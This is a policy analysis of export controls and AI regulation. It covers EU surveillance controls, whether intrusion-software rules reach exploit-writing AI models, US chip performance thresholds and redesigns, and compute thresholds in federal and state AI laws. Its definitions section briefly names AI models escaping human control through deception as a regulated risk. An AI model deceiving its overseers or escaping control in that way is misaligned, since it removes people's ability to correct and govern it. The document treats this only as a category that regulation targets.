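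Facial recognition has many harmless uses, such as unlocking a phone, and is not covered automatically. Software that can monitor or analyse stored video could be covered, but officials must examine whether its developer specially designed it for covert surveillance. SIPRI finds this ambiguous because many of the most worrying uses rely on cameras that everyone can see. The guidelines partly address this by allowing surveillance in a public place to count as covert if someone diverts the images to a purpose that the people filmed don't know about. This is a sensible description of the harm, but the diversion happens after the sale, while "specially designed" concerns what the developer intended beforehand.

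Deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic, poses the same problem. Network operators use it to block attacks, and some surveillance systems depend on it. In SIPRI's reading, the guidelines may cover such components when a company sells them as civilian products and a customer later builds them into a surveillance system, but only if the developer specially designed them for covert surveillance. That will often be hard to prove for a component with a real civilian market.

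In SIPRI's view, the EU's control list includes only "single-use" surveillance tools, made for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have avoided listing tools with broad civilian uses for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate security products. The catch-all was meant to reach some of those tools, but by October 2024 authorities had made little use of it. SIPRI thought one likely reason was exporters' confusion about how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples of products that might need a licence, but the final guidelines contain no case studies.

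### Licences, refusals and continued sales

EU member states refuse few applications to export cyber-surveillance items. In 2024 they received 320 applications, issued 293 licences and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Most applications were for telecommunications interception systems, and only 18 were for intrusion software. Refusals made up about 4% of that year's decisions, down from about 6% in 2023, when member states issued 330 licences and refused 20.

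A low refusal rate has at least two possible explanations. Companies may have stopped applying for sales they expected officials to block, which would mean the controls were working, or officials may have approved sales they should have refused. The Commission's enforcement figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Member states reported 270 infringements and 144 penalties in 2024, but these cover all dual-use goods, from machine tools to chemicals, and don't show whether any penalty concerned spyware.

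Export records obtained by campaigners support the second explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that the EU has failed to stop surveillance exports to governments that abuse human rights. BalkanCSD reports exports of interception systems and intrusion software from countries such as Bulgaria and Poland to destinations including Azerbaijan and Rwanda. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) adds that between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria licensed sales to countries likely to use the equipment for repression.

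This evidence is limited because only about half of the 27 member states answered the organisation's requests for information, Quartz (2026) reported, and some of the Bulgarian licences may predate the 2021 regulation. A licence also doesn't prove that the buyer spied on a particular activist. But better definitions would not have prevented the failure in the Bulgarian cases, because the products were already subject to control and officials approved the exporters' licence applications.

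The Commission has since begun reviewing the regulation. A public consultation was due to close in October 2026 (MLex, *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls*, 2026). A trade official said the review would examine the cyber-surveillance controls (Yang, *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review*, 2026).

### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

The drafters of the Wassenaar entries were thinking of spyware platforms, not AI models that could write exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a method for taking over a Linux machine. If that method defeats the machine's protections and makes it follow outside instructions, it is probably intrusion software, which Wassenaar members chose not to control. The model is closer to the controlled category because it can generate intrusion software.

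But the entry covers only software "specially designed" or modified for that task, and Anthropic says the model's hacking ability results from its general skill with code. An American official could argue that the designer's purpose doesn't matter, since the first catch in the 2013 definition covers software with properties "peculiarly responsible" for a listed function. Anthropic could reply that the model uses the same skill to write accounting programs, so the skill isn't peculiar to intrusion. Even if the official won that argument, the release for general-purpose items might still exempt the model.

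A specialised version would fall under the entry more easily. If a company fine-tunes a model on working exploits so that it writes better ones, it has modified the model to generate intrusion software. Because the entry also says "or modified", the American releases might not exempt the model. Software that lets a model direct attacks on many computers could also count as "command and control" software. The entry could therefore cover a modestly capable hacking model built by a security firm but not a far more capable general-purpose model.

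The controls are less likely to cover systems that only find flaws, because finding a flaw is different from generating intrusion software. Their reports might count as technology for developing such software, but the exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers reports sent to the people responsible for fixing the flaws. Claude Code Security seems to fit that exemption well when the customer maintains the software. It becomes harder to separate finding flaws from generating intrusion software when a customer asks for proof that a flaw is real and the same model responds with a working exploit.

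Whether export controls apply also depends on how a developer offers its model. If the model stays on the developer's computers, a foreign customer receives its answers and not the software, so a control on exporting software may not apply. If the developer publishes the weights, the American entries do not apply, because BIS does not regulate published software and technology. Wassenaar and the EU also exempt software that is generally available to the public, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes. These exemptions protect researchers who share security tools openly, but they would also exempt a published model that anyone could use for attacks.

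The European catch-all has a different gap, because it concerns surveillance of people. It could cover an AI system built to read dissidents' messages secretly, but not one built to shut down a power station. The guidelines expressly exclude intrusion software from the cyber-surveillance category if it modifies a system. According to SIPRI, the catch-all might cover vulnerability scanners, which help organisations test their defences and help attackers find targets. A general-purpose model is a weaker candidate, since it is rarely designed mainly for covert surveillance.

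Governments could write a new control-list entry for models that can produce working exploits, whatever their developers intended. Adding it to the Wassenaar list would require consensus, and SIPRI considered even a Swiss proposal on phone-hacking tools unlikely to succeed soon because the members were politically divided. In 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU list when the international groups could not agree on them. The United States can also act without a new entry, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department used an export order to restrict two Anthropic models.

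## Export controls on AI chips

Exporters of hacking tools have to interpret phrases such as "specially designed" and "command and control". For AI chips, the US government instead put numerical limits on the control list. From October 2022 a company could compare a chip's speed with these limits to see whether it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. A month later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a product that fell below one of the limits.

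Officials had a reason to prefer a capability test for chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which draws civilian companies and research into military work. The follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that this strategy made it much harder to identify sales that would have only civil uses. An end-use control is weak if officials can't tell civilian from military use, so BIS restricted powerful chips for every buyer in China. It also kept an end-use control for parts going into Chinese supercomputers.

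One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly contain older chips made in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that some do, but replied that hypersonic missiles need advanced chips, as do the supercomputers that help design weapons.

### The 2022 limits and the A800

Under the 2022 entry, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The limit on processing was a score of 4,800. Exporters calculated a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its score is roughly the same for both.

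The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for data moving between the chip and other chips, excluding memory. Large AI models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide the work among thousands. These chips must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection can leave their processors idle.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it barely reached both limits. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which has the same processing speed but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a Chinese version of the newer H100, called the H800. Both score 15,832, more than three times the processing limit, but the H800 exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Neither Chinese version needed a licence under the new entry. Both still fell under an entry with lower thresholds,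 but BIS controlled that entry only for anti-terrorism reasons. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes it as covering chips with 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second of data exchange.

The drafters anticipated simple reconfiguration by covering chips "programmable to have" the restricted connection speed. A software setting that a customer could reverse would therefore not have exempted a chip. Nvidia told reporters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The control panel in *Lachman*, by contrast, could be reconfigured by turning a switch.

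A design-intent test would have caught both chips, since Nvidia made and sold them for AI data centres. But it would also have caught data-centre chips too weak to matter. The 2022 test covered only chips that reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the controls by lowering only the less valuable figure. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones.

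### The 2023 formulas

The replacement took effect in November 2023 and dropped connection speed from the main entry, which exporters know by its number, 3A090. BIS also had to repair the measure of processing. Commenters had pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", so two engineers could calculate different scores for the same chip. The new measure is total processing performance (TPP):

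TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's score under the export rules is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes the 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Advertised speeds usually include this doubling already, so an exporter can calculate the score by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must ignore the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which often doubles the advertised speed.

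The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the formula counts only parts made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller data-centre chips. Suppose a company divides an 800-square-millimetre chip scoring 8,000 into four equal chips. Each scores 2,000, well below 4,800, but the density is still 10. The entry covers all four under its density limits:

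| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful chips | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Dividing the chip into six would get around the entry, because each piece would score 1,333. The buyer would then have to connect six chips to do the work of one, which would be slower and use more power.

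The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China, because BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

Anyone can calculate the scores from Nvidia's published specifications. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a peak of 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 330.3 × 16, or 5,285. Its die measures about 609 square millimetres, so its density is 8.7. The RTX 4090D, which Nvidia released for China soon after the new rule, uses the same die at the same peak clock speed but has 14,592 working cores instead of 16,384. That reduces the peak to 294.2 trillion and the TPP to 4,707. The H20, a data-centre chip for China, has a peak of 148 trillion.

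| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Position under the 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 and A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 and H800 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 trillion | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 trillion | 4,707 | 7.7 | 3A090.a by density, but exempt as a gaming chip |
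| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below every limit |

The H20 falls just below the control thresholds, with a TPP 32 points under 2,400 and a density a little under 3.2. Nvidia could keep the density that low only by using a large die, since a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres. The H20 has about the same die area as the H100 but 15% of its processing speed. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need 3,000 square millimetres to avoid the controls, more than three times the largest die that manufacturers can print in one piece.

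### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

Many gaming chips exceed the density limit of 5.92 because they do a lot of work on a small die. BIS therefore added a note that exempts any chip not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", provided its TPP is below 4,800. BIS said the note was meant to keep the expanded limits from covering more and more ordinary chips as those chips improved.

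This clause leads to different treatment for two Nvidia cards built around the same die. The L4, a data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which puts it in the stricter tier. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, exceeds the same limits by more, with a TPP of about 2,570 and a density of 8.7, but it is exempt because Nvidia made it for gamers. The RTX 4080 and the 4090D are exempt under the same clause.

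Because of the words "or marketed", a chip is exempt only if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A company that designs a chip for games and then advertises it to cloud providers loses the exemption, and so does one that designs a data-centre chip and markets it for games. As with drug paraphernalia, advertising is evidence of purpose that a seller can easily change. The control entry doesn't define marketing or specify whose marketing counts. Product pages, sales presentations and lists of recommended uses are obvious evidence, but it is less clear whether a card that Nvidia sells to gamers would lose the exemption if an independent dealer advertised racks of them for AI.

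Since late 2017, Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software has prohibited most use in data centres. The company had a commercial reason for this restriction, because its data-centre cards cost far more. It also wrote the restriction years before these export rules, which makes it more convincing evidence of the gaming cards' intended purpose than a statement drafted in response to the rules. However, the licence doesn't stop a buyer in Shenzhen from using the cards in a data centre anyway.

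Below the ceiling of 4,800 in total processing performance, BIS accepts the risk that some gaming cards will be used for AI, in return for leaving a large consumer market alone. Above it, chips are controlled whatever their purpose, although purpose still affects how strict the control is. The 2023 rule created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for gaming chips above the ceiling and data-centre chips in the lower tier. For exports to China, the exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to object. Sales to military users didn't qualify. An exporter could have sought the exception for an RTX 4090, but not for an H100.

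BIS has also excluded some types of equipment from the entry for computers. It told commenters that the entry is for general-purpose computers, so routers, network security appliances and DNA-sequencing machines fall outside it, even if they contain a chip that reaches the limits. A chip can thus be released because the machine containing it has a specialised purpose.

Chip factories presented a harder case, because a factory may know a chip's layout without knowing how it will be sold. In October 2024 Reuters reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had stopped supplying a Chinese designer, Sophgo, after a chip made for it matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS reversed the burden of proof. According to ArentFox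 Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, officials now presume that certain advanced chips exported by factories and packaging companies are data-centre chips in the stricter tier. Exporters can rebut the presumption, for example by working with a designer that BIS has approved. Simply stating that a chip is for phones is no longer enough, which closes the declared-purpose loophole better than any definition of "marketed" could. However, honest designers without approved status have to prove that their products are harmless.

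### Gaming cards in AI work

People do use gaming cards for AI. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 33 billion weights on a single consumer card in less than 12 hours. They did this by storing the model in 4-bit form and training only a small set of added weights. Adapting a model this way takes much less work than training one from scratch, but it can make a general model suitable for a restricted use, as in the drone example.

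In November 2023 the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese workshops were taking apart thousands of RTX 4090 gaming cards and moving the chips to slimmer boards with coolers suited to servers. Later reports described cards rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory, up from 24. In 2024 the American company tiny corp published a modified driver that let several 4090s exchange data directly, a feature Nvidia had left disabled. Each change removed a limitation that had separated the gaming card from a data-centre product, but none altered its TPP.

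Gaming cards remain poor substitutes for data-centre chips in training the largest models. The 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100, but the A100 has up to 80 gigabytes of memory and a fast direct connection to other chips. TPP also overstates the 4090's training performance, because it uses the card's peak of 330.3 trillion operations per second, which applies only when the chip keeps its running totals in 16-bit form. Developers usually train with more precise 32-bit totals, which halve the 4090's speed but do not slow the A100. The exemption for gaming chips therefore seems reasonable for large-scale training, BIS's main concern. But the rules then offer less protection against smaller projects that a few dozen cards could handle, such as fine-tuning an existing model for surveillance.

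### How much weaker were the redesigned chips?

Critics of fixed limits can point to the A800, H800, RTX 4090D and H20, all of which Nvidia tailored to meet the published limits. Defenders can reply that the rule is working as intended if a manufacturer has to weaken its product to sell it. Both arguments depend on how much performance the buyers lost.

Export controls seem to have reduced the H800's training performance very little. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports between 385 and 432 trillion useful operations per second from each chip, depending on the method of counting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, reports 380 to 430 trillion for each unrestricted H100 used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

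That comparison makes the H800 look better than it was, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster, and Meta was coordinating up to 16,000 chips, which wastes more time. To work around the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers arranged for chips to exchange data while calculating and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic, though some of that work would have been necessary on any chip. Even so, a good engineering team could recover much of what the 2022 rule had taken away. BIS took about a year to close the gap in the rule, and the chips sold in the meantime remained usable.

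The H20's performance was cut much further. Its peak is 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989.5 trillion for the H100, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. This is a serious handicap for training.

Running a finished model can depend more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, or piece of a word. The H20, the replacement for the restricted H100, reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, while the H100 reads 3,350. With a 70-gigabyte model serving one user, the H20 could read the weights 57 times per second and the H100 48 times, which makes the H20 about 19% faster at this task. Neither measure in the 2023 entry includes memory speed.

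When a service answers many users at once, each reading of the weights serves all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes important again. Engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group reported in 2025 that a server with eight H20s, running DeepSeek's R1 model, could take in about 16,500 tokens per second or produce about 5,700. The developers of SGLang, the software Ant used, had reported about 52,300 and 22,300 per server with eight H100s, running a DeepSeek model of the same design. The H100 servers were thus roughly three times as fast at taking in tokens and four times as fast at producing them, although these ratios are approximate because the tests used different prompt lengths and arrangements. The results suggest that the H20 was useful for running models but clearly weaker than the H100 in a large service.

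The criticism that export limits invite redesign is strong against the 2022 rule but much weaker against its successor. Designers will reduce whatever a limit measures and keep everything else. The 2022 rule measured connection speed, so buyers lost something that software could partly replace. Under its successor, which measured processing and silicon area together, they lost most of the chip's training power but kept its memory.

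### The H20 letter and its reversal

The government next restricted chips by memory speed, without rewriting the entry. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China needed a licence. It did this through an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose a requirement on one company. Nvidia disclosed in a stock-market filing that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

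A letter can take effect at once and cover a capability that the list omits, but other companies can't look up its terms as they can a published limit. The letter also didn't end the redesigns. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had prepared another chip for China with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the limit of 1,400 set in April.

By then the government had changed its mind about the H20. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The chip's capability had not changed between April and July, and its TPP was 2,368 throughout.

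### H200-class chips in 2026

The next change concerned the H200, a much more powerful chip with the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a summary on JD Supra. The implementing rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published in January, kept such chips on the control list. It replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

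The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also named, has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The limits seem to have been set to fit these two existing products, with a little room to spare. Nvidia's later B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is outside them. The rule thus allows sales of an older generation of chips but not the newer one. It made the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, eligible for approval nine months after the government had stopped sales of the H20.

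Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is a fair point, since a fixed limit that captured the best chips in 2022 captures mediocre ones a few years later. But it justifies raising the limits only if the danger depends on how far China is behind the best American chips. If a certain amount of computing is enough to design a weapon, it will still be enough after Nvidia releases a faster chip.

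According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the licences require the Chinese buyer to have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. These tests, done before export, can't establish how the buyer's customers will use the chips.

Critics in Congress questioned how officials were using their discretion. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, including chips for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed to sell through possible smuggling fronts. Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster,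 according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the H200 chips approved for export had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then China was also restricting imports. The first H200s under Chinese import licences arrived in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each buyer had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland.

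Nvidia's sales of licensed data-centre products to China then grew briefly, reaching $2.4 billion in its third quarter, but it had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. The computing reaches the customer over the internet, so no restricted hardware enters China. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate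 parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings.

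The rule combines a capability test for the chip, a limit on the total amount of computing and an end-use control based on the customer. It also applies after the sale, so a data centre operator in Brazil that buys chips for local customers needs a licence once it rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

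A BIS rule now requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule also formally withdrew the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, including its control on the weights of some AI models, and left factories and packaging companies with fewer ways to rebut the presumption that a chip is for data centres.

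BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which suggest products in online shops or posts on social media, from the remote-access control. It reasoned that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption recreates the declared-purpose loophole, because the chips that rank shopping suggestions can also train a language model. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H200s for its recommender system and use them to train a language model at night, and the data-centre operator would need a way to detect it.

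## Definitions of dangerous AI models by computing power and capability

The chip rules limit how fast a machine can calculate. American rules for AI models mostly use a related measure, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Specialists call this training compute, and a legal trigger set at a certain amount of it is a compute threshold. Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which are hard to measure and can't be measured at all before the model exists.

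### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed the first of these texts in October 2023. The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with size and breadth. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights), learn from broad data and work in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

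- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target
- escaping human control through deception

The order's definition did not depend on the developer's purpose. A model also qualified if it "could be easily modified" to perform dangerously, even if it did not do so at release. It still qualified if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. The order thus treated a model's refusals as something a customer could undo, much as the prosecutors in *Lachman* treated the switch on the control panel.

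The order did not define "easily", so one official might have taken it to mean an afternoon's work on a rented computer, and another to mean anything much cheaper than training a new model.

The order also needed a trigger that would work at once, because officials had no agreed tests for these abilities. It told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for which models companies had to report. Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as genes. A separate clause, covering foreign customers who rented American computers, legally treated compute as capability. Until the department decided otherwise, a model "shall be considered" potentially useful for malicious hacking if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a sufficiently large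 cluster.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The 10^26 figure remained in other texts.

### Why officials count operations

Meta's engineers got about 400 trillion useful operations per second from each H100 chip when they trained the largest Llama 3 model. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 290 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $139 million. The 2023 order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, so reaching it would cost about $139,000 under the same assumptions, which a university laboratory might be able to pay.

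*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how researchers' ideas about scale became policy. Studies had found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute together. Other researchers reported abilities in large models that smaller ones lacked, which encouraged officials to think of danger as a threshold that a developer might cross. The policy scholar Ben Buchanan argued that, of the three ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and compute), compute gave the United States the most durable strategic advantage, because a few suppliers make the advanced chips and governments can control their export.

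There is also a practical case for using compute, much of it implicit in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The law requires officials to review its definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the answer is simple to work out, and whether outsiders can check it. A capability test does badly on the first criterion because it requires a finished model, whereas a developer planning a training run knows roughly how much compute it will use.

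### The model-weights rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department applied the same figure to exports in its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", issued five days before Biden left office. The framework controlled chips and the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It placed the weights in the technology group of the control list, under a new entry, 4E091. This would have settled an open question by treating these models' weights as technical information rather than software.

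The rule's restrictions depended on a model's destination, not its developer's purpose. Gupta and Reddie describe easier access for trusted allies, strict refusals for countries of concern and compute-based quotas for the rest. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had published. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to even a single customer in many countries, but could have posted the same weights online without one. This exemption followed the usual American treatment of published information, and it made sense only while the most dangerous models stayed closed.

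Within four months the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie argue that the rule was easy to abandon because officials had never specified the harm it was meant to prevent, so nobody had to show that the danger had passed. But the 2023 order did list specific harms, and Trump still revoked it on the first day of his second term. A clearer definition might therefore have improved the debate without saving the rule.

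### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A draft of the bill let developers exempt a large model before training it if they determined that it would not come close to having a hazardous capability, allowing a margin for safety and for later modification. This would have spared harmless large models, but developers would have had to predict the abilities of models they had not yet built. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing the exemption.

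Newsom signed the milder SB 53 in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

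The word "designed" makes the developer's purpose a small part of the definition. A developer might claim that it designed a huge model only to write code, though a court could infer otherwise from the training data and how customers use the model. Few of the companies now training such models could make this claim, because they advertise their models' generality. A more serious gap is that a model truly designed for biology may fall outside the definition however much compute it used, because its output isn't general and neither California nor New York kept the 2023 order's lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

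The law uses compute to decide which developers it covers and considers capability at a later stage. Covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they identify abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose the tests themselves. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

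Developers must also publish each frontier model's intended uses. A company that lists only "office work" has the same duties as one that lists "security research", whereas under the export rules a civilian marketing plan can release an item from controls. A developer could face a penalty if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The original definition in New York's RAISE Act required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A clause addressing distillation also covered some smaller models of similar ability if their compute cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports. The governor then negotiated amendments with lawmakers, and the final act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026)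 explain.

The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word, so it no longer includes the clause on smaller models. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The exemption depends on who is doing the work and why, so it could cover a university but not a company training the same model.

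### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Both states count a developer's later training towards the total. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the model's reasoning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model.

Suppose that company A publishes the first version and company B gives it the same extra training. The resulting model could be identical, but B seems to fall outside both laws because they define a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". A is also outside them because it stopped short of the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that in New York, companies that only host other people's models or build applications on them are not frontier developers.

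Exempting companies that adapt a model using little compute of their own protects thousands of small firms from duties they could not meet, but it also means that nobody has to report on a dangerous adaptation made this way. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball takes the opposite approach, making anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version. SB 1047 would have taken a middle approach, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model, but few harmful adaptations would cost nearly that much.

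### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds the same basic structure in three federal proposals under consideration in early December 2026. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* discusses the version that she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, which started from 10^26 operations and then sorted developers by revenue and spending. An earlier discussion draft, from June, left out companies with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a small company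 could have trained a model above the threshold without becoming a "frontier developer." The July bill required a public report on each new or "substantially modified" model, including its intended uses, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under both bills, the release decision would depend mainly on what the model can do, regardless of what its developer intended. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

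SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or limit the "inputs" to developing them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

This table compares the texts with the most specific coverage rules.

| Text | What triggers coverage | Role of purpose | Changes to a model |
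| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order, definition | Size, breadth and dangerous abilities | None | Covers a model that someone could "easily" make dangerous |
| 2023 order, interim reporting | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | No separate rule |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and a general design | Small, through "designed for generality" | Counts the developer's own later training |
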